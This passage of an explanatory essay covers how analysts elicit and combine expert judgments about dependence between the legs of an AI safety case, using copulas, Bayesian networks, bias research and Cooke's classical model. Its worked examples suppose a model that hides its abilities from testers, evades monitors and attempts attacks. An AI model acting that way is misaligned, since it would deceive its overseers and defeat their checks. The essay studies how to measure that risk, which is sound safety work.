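Copulas can still be useful for yes-or-no claims when there are many of them. *Modeling correlated discrete uncertainties in event trees with copulas* (Wang, Dyer and Butler, 2015) extends the method to discrete uncertainties because it needs far fewer assessments than asking for every conditional probability. The copula then supplies the probabilities that weren't elicited, as the minimum-information rule did for the oil company, and here the choice of copula family does affect the result. For the three legs with doubts of 0.05 and pairwise joint doubts of 0.01, a normal copula gives a joint doubt in all three of about 0.0034, while minimum information gives 0.0042. The reviewer's answers don't favour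 either figure, so with only three legs it is better to ask her for the joint doubt directly.

### When the reviewer is unsure of a rate

Sometimes a reviewer has to judge a rate rather than whether a claim is true or false. For example, she may be unsure what share of attacks the safeguards miss. Suppose her median for that share is 1 in 1,000, with a 5% chance that the share exceeds 1 in 100. She gives the same two figures for the share of sessions in which the model attempts an attack. The share of sessions that end in a successful attack is the product of the two rates. Its expected value depends on how likely both rates are to be high at once, so the analyst needs a copula to combine her two distributions into a joint one.

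The analyst asks for the probability that one rate is above its median if the other is, and the reviewer answers 0.7. Under a normal copula, this implies a correlation of sin(π(0.7 − 0.5)) ≈ 0.59. If both rates also follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the expected share of sessions with a successful attack is about 22 in a million. If the rates were independent, it would be about 7 in a million.

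Copulas other than the normal also match the answer of 0.7, but they differ in the tails, the extreme values that matter most to a safety case. *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence* (Zhang and Shields, 2020) gives formulas for several common ones. Each copula in the table except the independent one is matched to an answer of 0.7 at the median. The other columns show the chance that one rate exceeds its 95th or 99th percentile if the other exceeds its own.

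| Copula | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Frank | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Normal | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gumbel | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reversed Clayton | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Two quantities have upper tail dependence if this chance stays above zero as the percentile approaches 100. It falls to zero for the Frank copula, and for the normal copula at any correlation below 1. For the Gumbel and reversed Clayton copulas in the table, it approaches about 0.49 and 0.59. If harm requires both rates to be in their top 5%, the same reviewer's answer gives a probability of harm of 0.008 under the Frank copula and 0.030 under the reversed Clayton.

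Engineers often assume independence or a normal copula because both are easy to work with. Zhang and Shields tested these assumptions on a glass-fibre composite, predicting its properties from those of its constituents. Both assumptions biased the prediction, whereas a method that weighed several copulas against the data approached the true value with more data. A reviewer of a safety case has no such data, so the analyst has to ask her about the tails of the joint distribution.

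Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Judgment research coda*, describes a study of ice sheets and sea-level rise in which experts first gave the usual probability that one quantity would exceed its median if the other did. They then gave the probability that one would exceed their 95th percentile if the other did, which would be 0.05 if the quantities were independent. The two answers let the analysts choose between copulas without tail dependence (the normal and the Frank) and copulas with it (the Gumbel and the reversed Clayton). One expert's answers, with rank correlations from −0.84 to 0.92, led to a reversed Clayton copula for four pairs of quantities and a normal copula for five, so using a single family for all nine pairs would have misrepresented that expert. Aspinall adds that critics have blamed copulas without tail dependence for encouraging excessive risk-taking on Wall Street.

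Without the extra question, an answer of 0.7 at the median is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1 at the 95th percentile, and only the choice of a copula family narrows that range. Two answers don't determine the whole copula either. According to *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018), no number of questions could single out one distribution without a restrictive assumption about its form. The paper's method lets the expert add detail wherever she thinks it matters, such as in one corner of the tail. Before each answer, the analyst shows her the range that her earlier answers allow and explains what its limits mean. When she stops, a minimum-information rule fills in the rest, so the same caution about leaning toward independence applies.

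The analyst should choose the percentile based on the safety claim. Suppose the developer counts the safeguards as inadequate if they miss more than 1% of attacks, and the reviewer's 95th percentile for the miss rate is 1%. The analyst should then ask about the 95th percentile. If the other leg's failure threshold is also at its 95th percentile, the tail question is the same as asking how likely one leg is to fail given that the other does.

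### Three or more quantities

With more than two quantities, correlations that are each possible can be impossible together. Suppose a reviewer gives a correlation of 0.9 between the model's hacking skill and its success at evading the monitor, 0.9 between evasion and how often it attempts attacks, and 0 between skill and attempts. No joint distribution has all three, because if the first two are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62. Correlations can occur together only if their matrix is positive semidefinite, and software can adjust a reviewer's figures until it is. Werner and colleagues warn that the reviewer's confidence in the result then depends on whether she accepts the adjustment.

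Yes-or-no legs have the same problem. If three legs each have a doubt of 0.1, pairwise joint doubts of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 each satisfy the Fréchet bounds, but they cannot all be right. If the safeguards leg has a joint doubt of 0.09 with each of the other two legs, those two must have a joint doubt of at least 0.08. An analyst who checks the answers only pair by pair will miss this inconsistency.

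A vine builds a joint distribution for continuous quantities out of two-variable copulas, some of them conditional. For skill, evasion and attempts, the analyst uses one copula for skill and evasion, another for evasion and attempts, and a third for skill and attempts given the level of evasion. The reviewer can give any value from −1 to 1 for each of the three correlations without contradicting herself. If the first two are 0.9 and the conditional one is 0, the normal copula implies a correlation of 0.81 between skill and attempts. Each pair can have its own copula family, with or without tail dependence.

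Ten quantities still need 45 copulas, and the later questions have longer conditions. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (Hosack, 2023) reduces the burden by asking only for conditional medians. The analyst introduces hypothetical results one at a time and keeps them in place, so the expert never has to forget one she has already imagined. When further results stop changing her predictions, the analyst can cut the vine short and treat the remaining pairs as conditionally independent. Non-parametric Bayesian networks similarly assign a rank correlation, conditional where necessary, to each arrow in a diagram.

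### Modelling the shared cause

An ordinary Bayesian network represents the reasons for the dependence. Each node is an uncertain fact, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second's probability depends on the first. The analyst needs one probability for each node with no incoming arrows. For every other node, the analyst needs a probability for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

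Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, argue that the analyst should settle the structure of such a diagram before asking for any numbers. Experts are typically much surer of their beliefs about structure than of their probabilities. They also tend to list measured quantities and overlook the underlying drivers. For a safety case, a reviewer might list test scores and monitoring logs but omit the possibility that the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

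The missing arrows represent the independence assumptions, but experts naturally look for meaning in the arrows that are drawn. Wilkerson and Smith therefore translate each missing arrow into a plain question. In a network about food insecurity, an analyst might ask whether knowing a neighbourhood's disposable income would help predict the government benefits its residents receive. The question might remind an expert that income determines eligibility, so she would add an arrow. For a safety case, the analyst could ask: "If you already knew whether the model was hiding its abilities, would learning that the inability leg is false tell you anything more about the propensity leg?" If the reviewer says no, one shared cause is enough to connect the two legs.

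Suppose she says no and gives a 0.02 chance that the model hides its abilities and intentions during testing. If it does, she thinks the inability leg is false with probability 0.9 and the propensity leg with probability 0.5. If it doesn't, she puts both probabilities at 0.05.

| Does the model hide? | Probability | Inability leg false | Propensity leg false | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
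| No | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.0115 |

In each of the first two rows, the analyst multiplies the two probabilities, because the reviewer considers the legs independent once she knows whether the model hides. The bottom row is the average of those rows, weighted by the probability of each case. Her joint doubt is 0.02 × 0.45 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or 0.0115. Multiplying her overall doubts gives 0.067 × 0.059, or 0.0040, so an analyst who ignored the shared cause would understate the joint doubt almost threefold. The phi coefficient is only 0.13, which few people would find alarming.

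Almost four fifths of the joint doubt comes from the 2% chance that the model is hiding. If another reviewer agreed with everything except that number and put it at 5%, her joint doubt would be 0.025. The network lets the two reviewers see where they disagree and which evidence would help, which a correlation alone does not. They can also use it to work out how one discovery should affect the rest of the case. If the inability leg turned out to be false, the probability that the model was hiding would rise from 2% to 27%, and the doubt in the propensity leg would rise from 5.9% to 17%.

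A leg with several possible causes of failure needs more numbers, because the table doubles in length with every yes-or-no cause. One shortcut, the noisy-OR model, assumes that each cause acts separately. Suppose hiding alone would make the inability leg false with probability 0.9, a flawed set of tests alone with probability 0.4, and the leak, which covers everything outside the network, with probability 0.05. If all of them are present, the leg is true only if none of them makes it false, so it is false with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.94. Werner and colleagues report an experiment in which Zagorecki and Druzdzel had people learn by simulation what made an imaginary rock defy gravity. Asking about the strength of each cause, with a leak, gave more accurate results than asking for every conditional probability. The participants had watched the causes at work, which a reviewer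 of a new AI model has rarely been able to do.

In *The underlying event model for approximating probabilistic dependence among binary events*, Keefer (2004) developed an even smaller version for oil prospects, research projects and lawsuits. It needs only the probability of each event and one conditional probability. In numerical studies it came closer to the true joint probabilities than common approximations did, but Bickel and Smith considered it too restrictive for general use in exploration, where some wells have more in common than others. Different pairs of legs in a safety case may also share different causes of failure. Hiding by the model could defeat the inability and propensity legs, while a more skilled attacker could defeat the inability and safeguards legs.

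### Causes that nobody listed

A copula doesn't require a list of causes, so it can represent dependence that a reviewer senses but can't explain. But without that list, nobody can tell how the correlation should change when one of the causes does. Suppose a reviewer gave a correlation of 0.59 partly because one contractor ran both sets of tests, and the developer then hires a second contractor. She has to judge the whole correlation again, because she never specified how much of it was due to the shared contractor. Two reviewers could also both give 0.59 for unrelated reasons without noticing that each had missed the other's reasons.

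A network records the reasons, but it assumes the legs are independent apart from the causes shown on its diagram. In the worked example, the reviewer's doubts of 0.05 cover every way the legs could be false without the model hiding anything. If those failures had a phi coefficient of 0.3, perhaps because both legs relied on the same mistaken internal document, the joint doubt would be 0.025 instead of 0.0115. If they always happened together, it would be 0.058, just below the Fréchet upper bound of 0.059. The figure of 0.0115 therefore depends on the reviewer's "no" to the question about irrelevance at least as much as on her probabilities.

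A leak raises the doubt in each leg to allow for unlisted causes, but leaks are usually independent of one another, so they add little to the joint doubt. The analyst can instead add a node for some unlisted cause that would defeat both legs. If the reviewer gives it a probability of 0.01, her joint doubt rises from 0.0115 to about 0.021. She will find it hard to justify 0.01 over 0.002 or 0.03, since she doesn't know what the cause is. But leaving the node out amounts to guessing zero, and including it at least lets anyone who reads the network see the guess.

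Arbenz and Canestraro's method for insurance losses, which Werner and colleagues describe, has a similar weakness. Actuaries list the causes that could make one loss extremely large and judge how likely each is to be responsible. They then judge how likely each cause would be to make a second loss extreme too, multiply the two probabilities for each cause, and add up the products. The actuaries found this easy. But if their list covers only 80% of the ways the first loss could become extreme, the sum treats the other 20% as if they never made the second loss extreme.

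The analyst can partly check the network against the reviewer's answer to the direct conditional question from the previous interview. In the worked example, the network implies a 17% probability that the propensity leg is false if the inability leg is false. If she had said 30% when the analyst asked her directly, her joint doubt would have been 0.020. The analyst can show her the 17% and the 30% and ask why they differ. She may name a cause that belongs on the diagram, or she may decide that 30% was too high. If she can do neither, the analyst should record both joint doubts.

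## How well do people judge correlation?

Researchers test judgments of correlation in two ways. They ask about quantities whose correlation they can compute, such as height and weight, and measure how far each answer is from the correlation in the data. They also ask one person about the same pair in several formats and check whether the answers agree. Nobody can compute the correlation between two claims about a single AI model, so any estimate of a reviewer's accuracy has to start from tests on other topics.

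### Six formats tested on MBA students

Clemen and colleagues favoured asking for the correlation directly, based on a test against data. MBA students with basic training in statistics judged the relationships between height and weight, between individual stocks, and between stocks and market indices. The researchers converted the answers from the other formats into correlations and compared all the answers with the actual correlations.

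Direct estimates of the correlation were the most accurate. According to Werner and colleagues, conditional probability came fourth of the six formats and joint probability last, while concordance probability was reasonably accurate and seldom produced contradictions. Answers to the joint question often implied impossible correlations. For example, a student might put the chance that a man is above the median in both height and weight at 55%, which is impossible because only half of all men are above the median height.

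The joint question may have done poorly partly because of its scale. Under a normal copula, a joint answer of 30% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 and 35% to 0.59, so an error of five percentage points almost doubles the correlation. The conditional question has a scale twice as long, on which 60% corresponds to 0.31 and 65% to 0.45. Someone who is equally imprecise in both formats will therefore look less accurate in the joint one.

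A ranking of formats also doesn't show how accurate the best one is. An analyst may need to estimate a joint doubt to within a factor of two, and the typical error of the most accurate of six formats could still be larger than that. The ranking hasn't held up everywhere either, since a later comparison among fourteen experts on air pollution was inconclusive.

### Four formats and a check against the person's own beliefs

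In *Evaluation of elicitation methods to quantify Bayes linear models*, Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010) tested four methods on 23 postgraduates at the University of Strathclyde, looking for one they could use with reliability staff at the UK Ministry of Defence. The students judged three pairs of quantities: the life expectancies of men and women in the same country, the height and weight of male students, and the average distance a fleet of vehicles travels before failure and the distance for one vehicle. Each student used all four methods, in random order, in a session of about an hour.

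In one format, students were asked for the correlation directly. In the second, called direct calculation, the student estimates how much weight rises with height, and how uncertain she would still be about a man's weight if she knew his height. Suppose she expects 0.9 kg for each extra centimetre, heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, and her remaining uncertainty about weight has a standard deviation of 9 kg. Height then accounts for a standard deviation of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 kg, the total standard deviation is √(6.3² + 9²), or about 11 kg, and the correlation is 6.3/11, or 0.57.

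The other two formats begin with a man's weight and ask about his height. In adjusted expectation, the student learns that his weight differs from what she expected and says what height she now expects. In adjusted uncertainty, she learns that his weight is exactly what she expected and says how much her uncertainty about his height shrinks.

All the students agreed that each pair had a positive but imperfect correlation. An answer that implied a correlation of 1, or of 0 or below, therefore contradicted the student's own belief. Each format produced 69 answers, three from each student.

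| Format | Consistent with the student's belief | Implied 0, 1 or a negative correlation | Impossible correlation | Times preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 67 | 2 | 0 | 27 |
| Direct correlation | 57 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Adjusted expectation | 58 | 11 | 0 | 17 |
| Adjusted uncertainty | 41 | 25 | 3 | 7 |

The direct question did worse here than in the test on MBA students. About one direct answer in six contradicted the student's own view that the quantities were positively but imperfectly related. Direct calculation did best, but it has a built-in advantage because the analyst computes the total uncertainty from the student's two answers, so the correlation always falls between −1 and 1.

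All 25 inconsistent answers under adjusted uncertainty were zeros. Some students explained that learning one quantity would change what they expected of the other without making them any more certain of it. This is an easy mistake to make because, under a normal distribution, learning one quantity reduces the standard deviation of the other by only 13% at a correlation of 0.5, and by less than 5% at 0.3. A student who rounds such a small change to zero has reported that the two quantities are unrelated.

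The format also affected the size of the answers. Direct calculation gave a higher correlation than adjusted expectation 73% of the time and a higher one than the direct question 63% of the time. If all the formats had captured the same belief, both figures would be about 50%. With so few students, the 63% could be largely chance, but the 73% is less likely to be.

Werner and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that direct questions are more accurate than other formats, but Revie and colleagues wrote that their analysis could not determine which format was the most accurate. They did not compare any answers with real data, and they recommended direct calculation or adjusted expectation over the direct question. The case for direct questions therefore rests mainly on the experiments with MBA students and an earlier study by Clemen and Reilly. Robert Clemen is an author of both.

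### Graphs and familiar populations

Werner and colleagues cite Meyer, Taieb and Flascher (1997) as concluding that people judge a scatterplot by how far its points stray from a perfect correlation. If so, people would tend to underrate moderate correlations, because at a correlation of 0.5 the points are still 87% as spread out around the line as they would be with no correlation. The same arithmetic produced the zeros among the Strathclyde students. Gokhale and Press (1982), whose scatterplot findings Werner and colleagues and Clemen and Reilly report differently, also tested the concordance question and found it reasonably accurate.

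Kunda and Nisbett (1986) reached a similar conclusion about concordance. Werner and colleagues cite them, among others, for the condition that the person making the judgment must know the population well. A reviewer of frontier AI models may know only a few dozen models, and perhaps none for which the inability and safeguards arguments both failed.

### Explanations that push the answer up

Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, collected the errors that psychologists have found in judgments of dependence. Many of these errors begin with a causal explanation. Tversky and Kahneman (1980) asked people to compare the probability that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does with the probability that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equal, and 75 people said so, but 69 thought the first was higher and only 21 thought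 the second was. People seem to find it easier to reason from a cause to its effect, and they then judge the effect more probable. The wording may have confused some participants, so the figures may overstate the bias.

A reviewer judging "if the model can hide its skills, the monitor will miss the attack" reasons from cause to effect. For "if the monitor would miss the attack, the model can probably hide its skills", she has to reason from effect to cause, and she may underestimate its probability relative to the first. Psychologists have also found that people rate a conditional probability higher when they can easily imagine the scenario, and neglect scenarios that come to mind less readily. A reviewer who has just read a detailed account of a model deceiving its testers can easily imagine that scenario. She may have no comparable account of a weak model getting past a badly configured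 sandbox, or of a sandbox stopping a capable model.

Explanations can also make two events together seem more likely than one of them alone. Lagnado and Sloman (2006) asked whether a randomly selected man is more likely to have had more than one heart attack, or to have had more than one and be over 55. Most participants chose the second, although every man who fits it also fits the first. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A reviewer could make the same mistake by giving 2% to "the model could carry out the attack" and 3% to "the model could carry out the attack, and the safeguards would fail because it had hidden its skills from the people who designed them".

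Some people also take "and" to mean "and then", and give a conditional probability when the analyst wanted a joint one. For example, a reviewer might have 5% doubt in the inability leg and give the safeguards leg a 40% chance of being false if the inability leg is false. Her joint doubt is then 2%, but if she misreads the question she will say 40%. An analyst would catch that answer because it is far above the Fréchet upper bound of 5%.

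Kahneman and Tversky (1973) found that when people predict one measured quantity from another, they tend to give the second the same relative position as the first. Psychologists call this error insufficiently regressive prediction. If the correlation between height and weight is 0.5, the best prediction for a man whose weight is one standard deviation above the mean is a height half a standard deviation above the mean. People predict a height too close to one full standard deviation above. A reviewer who matched positions exactly when answering a conditional quantile question would imply a correlation of 1, even if she believed the relationship was weak.

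People sometimes see a correlation that doesn't exist. Chapman and Chapman (1969) used the term "illusory correlation" for judgments based on an existing false belief that two things go together. One likely source is availability, the tendency to judge something as common if examples come readily to mind. Psychologists have also found that people give too much weight to cases in which both things happened. The table shows a hypothetical reviewer's experience of 100 past models.

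| | Monitor failed | Monitor worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test was wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Capability test was right | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

An expert may well remember the six models out of 100 for which both the test and the monitor failed, because double failures make the most alarming reports. But the tests were wrong for 20% of the models and the monitors failed for 30%, so six double failures are what we would expect if the two kinds of failure were independent. She can find this out only by also counting the other 94 models, which nobody wrote reports about.

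### Counting the same evidence twice

In other experiments, people ignored correlations they had reason to consider. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, gave people pairs of investment problems. The two problems in each pair had different correlations between assets but offered the same set of attainable returns. Standard theory therefore predicts the same choice in both, but participants behaved very differently across the two. Eyster and Weizsäcker found evidence that people treat correlated assets as uncorrelated, and that many put half their money in each asset.

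In a simplified example of this mistake, stocks A and B are independent and equally risky, and an investor splits her money equally between them. A fund that is half A and half B then replaces B. If she again splits her money equally, overlooking the A already in the fund, she ends up with 75% in A and 25% in B, and the variance of her return rises by 25%. She could have kept the original mixture by putting everything in the fund.

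A safety reviewer faces the same problem when an outside evaluator's report partly summarizes the developer's own tests. If she weights the developer's and evaluator's reports equally, and half of the evaluator's conclusion rests on the developer's tests, three quarters of her judgment depends on the developer. The evaluator's report looks like independent confirmation, and its author may not have said how much of it came from the developer.

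Counting the same evidence more than once can change a probability a lot. Suppose a reviewer thinks the inability leg has a 20% chance of being false, and considers a clean result on a certain test five times as likely if the leg is true as if it is false. One clean result should lower the chance that the leg is false to about 4.8%, moving the odds from 1:4 to 1:20. If she reads three documents that all describe that one test and treats them as three separate tests, she lowers the odds to 1:500, a chance of 0.2%, which is about 1/24 of what it should be.

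If she makes the same mistake with the safeguards leg, she will have a doubt of 0.2% in each leg. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a joint doubt of 0.0004%. With the correct doubt of 4.8% in each leg, the joint doubt would be 0.23% if the legs were independent and could be as high as 4.8% if they shared a flaw. Double counting evidence within a leg and ignoring dependence between legs are separate errors, and a reviewer who doesn't ask where the evidence came from is likely to make both.

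People can also know that two things are related and still revise their beliefs too little. In a 1970 experiment by DuCharme, participants estimated a person's sex from their height. They underestimated how many tall people were men, as if height were weaker evidence than it is. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles call this the Bayesian likelihood bias, and note that critics have questioned how general it is.

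A reviewer who revises too little understates dependence. Suppose her doubt in the safeguards leg is 0.1, and she believes the inability leg is six times as likely to be false if the safeguards leg is false as if it is true. If she learns that the inability leg is false, she should raise the odds against the safeguards leg from 1:9 to 6:9, a doubt of 40%. If she behaves as though the factor were 2.5, she will say about 22%. With a doubt of 0.05 in the inability leg, her probability that both legs are false is then 0.011, when her beliefs imply 0.02. The suggested remedy is to ask for her starting doubt and the factor separately, and let the analyst do the multiplication.

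### Which way would a reviewer of AI safety arguments err?

Errors that begin with an explanation lead people to overestimate dependence, while neglecting dependence or revising their estimates too little leads them to underestimate it. Which errors dominate probably depends on whether anyone asks about dependence and how they word the question.

A reviewer who assesses each leg in its own chapter, and never considers them together, is in much the same position as the investors. Nothing prompts her to think about the correlation, and whoever combines her doubts is likely to multiply them as if they were independent. If an analyst asks her, "Suppose the model had hidden its abilities from the testers. What is the chance that the safeguards would fail too?", she has a vivid cause in mind and may revise her estimate too much. If the question is more abstract and names no cause, she has to find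 the connection herself and may revise too little.

These predictions come from experiments on eye colours, heart attacks and investments, in which the experimenter knew the right answer and nobody had an interest in the result. But a reviewer who is paid by the developer, or who has publicly warned about deceptive models, may have a reason to prefer one answer. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles treat such motives as a separate kind of bias that works the same way whether the question is about one quantity or several.

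The checks an analyst can run also catch errors in only one direction. If a reviewer's doubts about two alternative legs are 0.05 and 0.1, her joint doubt can't exceed 0.05, so the analyst can tell that an answer of 0.08 is too high. But if she overlooks a common cause and gives the independent answer, 0.005, her numbers are coherent. No check on them will reveal the omission, even if a careful look at the evidence would have led her to 0.02. For alternative legs, the errors these checks miss are therefore the ones that make the safety claim look stronger.

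An analyst can balance the questions to some extent. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles list remedies for the preference for causal stories, such as avoiding a single focal scenario, prompting experts for alternatives and using experts from different backgrounds. For each story in which both legs fail, the analyst could ask the reviewer for one in which the inability leg fails but the safeguards hold, and one in which the safeguards fail but the model still can't carry out the attack. The reviewer could then weigh these against the double failure before giving a number. It is hard to know whether this would make her estimate more accurate or only more moderate when nobody can test the model's legs until they fail.

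### Training, tables and feedback

Clemen and colleagues found that experience with the quantities and training in a particular format each improved performance somewhat. Averaging one person's answers across several formats also helped, although *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that averaging across people generally helps much more. The participants in Clemen's study already had some statistical training, so people who start with less may gain more from being taught.

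Changing the format sometimes helps more than practice. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) found the same incoherence in conditional probabilities that Clemen and colleagues later found. When they gave their experts a joint probability table, performance improved greatly, according to Werner and colleagues. The table has a cell for each combination of outcomes, and its rows and columns must sum to the probabilities of the individual outcomes. A reviewer could fill one in by imagining 1,000 models about which she has the same information as she has about this one, and estimating how many would fall in each cell.

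| | Safeguards would fail | Safeguards would hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model could carry out the attack | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Model could not | 80 | 870 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

With the totals fixed at 50 and 100, she chooses only one number and the others follow. If she puts 60 in the first cell, the one beside it becomes −10, and she will see at once that something is wrong. She can also read both conditional probabilities from the table, 20 out of 50 and 20 out of 100, which makes them hard to confuse. The counts themselves may help, since Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues (2000) found that people handle probabilities about single quantities more easily and accurately when they see them as frequencies.

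However, the table forces the reviewer's answers to agree, so the analyst can no longer learn whether they would have agreed without it. Asking for the two conditional probabilities first and filling in the table afterwards keeps that check and still lets the reviewer correct herself. Coherence is also easier to teach than accuracy, since the same table would be just as coherent with 5 or 50 in the first cell.

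Feedback on accuracy requires questions with known answers. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles recommend that analysts familiarise experts with the format, explain the common biases, and use simulation as well as feedback on training questions. For safety reviewers, an analyst could generate 1,000 imaginary models with doubts of 0.1 and 0.01 and a chosen dependence, let the reviewer look through them, and ask her to estimate the dependence before revealing it. After a few rounds she would have a feel for how phi behaves when the two doubts are small and unequal.

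That kind of practice would teach her what the numbers mean, but because the analyst invented the practice models and their dependence, it would not teach her whether this developer's capability tests and monitors share a flaw.

### From students to specialists

The Strathclyde researchers acknowledged the standard criticism of this research, that it relies heavily on university students and the findings may not apply to other people. They defended using students by arguing that theirs varied in statistical knowledge about as much as the engineers the researchers expected to work with. They also suggested that the MBA students had done so well with direct questions because they had just finished a course on correlation.

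Substantive expertise is knowledge of the subject, and normative expertise is skill with probability and statistics. The MBA students had some of both, because they knew about heights and had recently studied correlations. A specialist in AI evaluations has much more substantive expertise than they did and may have plenty of normative expertise. But few people, whatever their training, have practised judging the correlation between two rare yes-or-no events.

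Specialist knowledge doesn't seem to protect people from mistakes in reasoning about probability. Eddy (1982) reported that medical experts mistake the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer for the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray, an error called confusion of the inverse. They made it on questions about their own field, where they deal with test results constantly. A security engineer may well make the same mistake about the legs of a safety case.

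People's accuracy in judging correlation is less likely to carry over to AI safety reviews than their errors. It helped the students that they were judging ordinary quantities in a familiar population, with a known answer close to everyday experience. A reviewer of a frontier model has none of these advantages, and she faces conditions that lead people astray, including vivid causal stories and several documents that may draw on one source. The results on height and weight are therefore probably closer to the best she could do from intuition alone than to what an analyst should expect from her.

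A reviewer has advantages that the students lacked, however. The students made twelve judgments in about an hour, on quantities they could not investigate. A reviewer may have weeks, and she can ask who wrote the tests, read the monitor's configuration and talk to the engineers. She can sometimes discover, for example, that one contractor built both legs of the argument. She then has a reason for her estimate, which matters more for a single case than a general skill at guessing correlations.

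Reviewers finding the task easy is poor evidence that they do it well. Revie and colleagues later used their methods with decision makers on two Ministry of Defence projects, and neither found any part of the process difficult. They were assessing whether new equipment would be reliable enough to buy, and their comfort with the questions was the only result available. The direct question produced inconsistent answers from the students, but it was their second most popular format, apparently because it seemed to need only one number.

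## How does Cooke's classical model test and weight experts?

The Ministry of Defence decision makers found the questions easy, but nobody could check their answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, in which the analyst mixes the questions that matter with others whose answers are known or soon will be. The experts who do well on the checkable questions get more weight in the panel's combined answer.

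### From reactors to volcanoes

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Rasmussen report, a study of reactor accidents, along with its experts' raw estimates. In the 2021 interview *Building on Foundations*, Cooke recalls that publishing the estimates revealed very large differences between the experts. Analysts in the next round of studies recorded the experts' reasons and weighted everyone equally. Cooke's generation began to measure how well the experts did.

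Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed the two scores in 1988, and Cooke set out the model in his 1991 book, Experts in Uncertainty. Its name comes from an analogy with classical hypothesis testing. Cooke credits early applications at the European Space Agency's technical centre with starting the work, and joint European and American nuclear studies followed in the 1990s. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied on the model during the volcanic eruption that began in 1995, and also list uses in public health and civil aviation.

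### Seed questions and four bins

A seed question is one whose answer the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the expert does not. For example, *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) describes a panel of five investment managers who judged future office rents in Dutch cities. Sixteen of the study's 45 items were seed questions.

For each question, the expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If she gives 180, 200 and 240 for a rent index, she thinks there is a 5% chance it will fall below 180, an even chance it will fall below 200, and a 5% chance it will exceed 240. Her three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If her probabilities are right, over many questions 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% in the highest.

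The analyst counts how many true values fell in each bin and compares the shares with 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If s is an observed share, p the expected share and N the number of seeds, the test statistic is

2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds zero. The sum is the relative information, the same measure of distance that the minimum-information rule uses. For a perfectly calibrated expert whose answers are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because once three of the shares are known the fourth is fixed. The calibration score is the probability that such a variable would be at least as large as her statistic. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by bad luck.

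Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seeds.

| Bin | Expected share | A's seeds | A's s × ln(s/p) | B's seeds | B's s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 2 | 0.277 | 4 | 0.832 |
| 5th percentile to median | 0.45 | 3 | −0.122 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 0.45 | 3 | −0.122 | 1 | −0.150 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.05 | 2 | 0.277 | 3 | 0.538 |
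| Sum | 1 | 10 | 0.311 | 10 | 1.057 |
| Statistic (20 × sum) | | | 6.2 | | 21.1 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.10 | | 0.0001 |

A's 90% ranges missed four of the ten true values and B's missed seven. Both were overconfident, but A's score is about a thousand times B's. With ten seeds, the best possible counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which score 0.83.

A's score of 0.10 is lenient. A perfectly calibrated expert would miss four or more times out of ten only 1.3% of the time. The score is higher than that because the test also checks for other faults, such as medians that are nearly all too high. The score also depends on the number of seeds. If A had answered twenty seeds with the same proportions (4, 6, 6 and 4), her score would have been 0.006. A lower score means stronger evidence that an expert is miscalibrated, and that evidence grows with the number of seeds as well as with the degree of miscalibration.

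### Information

An expert could protect her calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also scores how much each answer narrows things down. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10%. The information score compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that interval, or evenly on a logarithmic scale. If r is the fraction of the interval that lies in a bin, the score is

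Σ p × ln(p/r)

Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. An expert whose percentiles are 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. If the second expert halves her range to 45, 50 and 55, she scores 1.76. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the seed questions. Because the interval depends on the other experts' answers, information scores can be compared only within the same study.

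Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that calibration scores in a panel routinely differ by factors of thousands, while even a twofold difference in information scores is notable. Experts' weights therefore depend mostly on calibration, and information separates experts who are similarly calibrated.

### From scores to weights

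An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores. The table includes A, B and a third expert, C, who has the best possible calibration with ten seeds but gives wide ranges.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 19.6% |
| B | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.0002 | 0.04% |
| C | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 80.3% |

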